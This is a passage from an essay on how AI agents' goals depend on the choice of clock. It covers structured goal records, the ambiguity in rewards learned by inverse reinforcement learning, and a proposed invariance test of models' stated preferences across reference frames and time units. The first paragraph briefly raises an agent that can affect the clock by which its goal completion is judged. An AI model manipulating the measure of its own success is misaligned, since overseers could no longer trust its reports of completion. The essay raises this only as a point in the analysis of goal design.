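But people also give these models explicit tasks. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent system can store its goals in a shared, structured record outside the model. The record can include each goal's source, priority and limits, and the evidence needed to show that the agent has completed it. According to the paper, such records don't determine which values a system should adopt, but they make its goals explicit and verifiable. A completion criterion that mentions time needs a clock, so the description test applies to it directly. The justification test does too if the agent can affect that clock.

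Learning a goal from examples doesn't remove the choice of clock either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed starting point and environment, an expert's behaviour determines the reward function only up to potential shaping and changes in situations the expert never encounters. No human expert encounters choices between benefits in different star systems, so human behaviour doesn't determine the reward for those choices.

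Suppose one reward function discounts by dates in the Sun's frame and another by dates in the frame of the microwave background. For events on Earth, the dates differ by about 40 minutes per century, so no realistic set of human choices would distinguish the two functions. For events 50 light-years away, the dates can differ enough to reverse some choices. Skalse and colleagues point out that such ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. It would be harmless for a model that runs a factory on Earth, but not necessarily for one that directs probes to other stars.

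Invariance can therefore still test a model's stated preferences, even if no formula lies behind them. This is a new proposal, not a published method. We could describe the choice between A and B to a model twice, once with the agent's dates and distances and once with the traveller's, and ask which benefit it would choose. If it chooses A the first time and B the second, it is using the dates without accounting for whose clock they refer to. We could then repeat both descriptions and instruct the model to discount by Earth's calendar. If the answers still differ, the model has either converted the dates incorrectly or failed to follow the instruction, and its working may show which.

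We could ask a simpler version without relativity, giving the same delays in months and then in days, or the same deadline in two time zones. These questions are closer to what models do now, and a change in the answer would be easier to interpret.

Passing the test wouldn't show that a model's values are good, since a model that always preferred the worse option would also pass. Nor would it show that the model acts on what it says; checking that would require repeating the test with real tasks. Philosophers of physics have reached a similarly modest view of invariance. In *General Relativity and Background Independence*, Vassallo (2026) reviews the attempts since Kretschmann to define theories without fixed background structure. He concludes that background independence is best used to diagnose and compare theories, not as a requirement for all of them.
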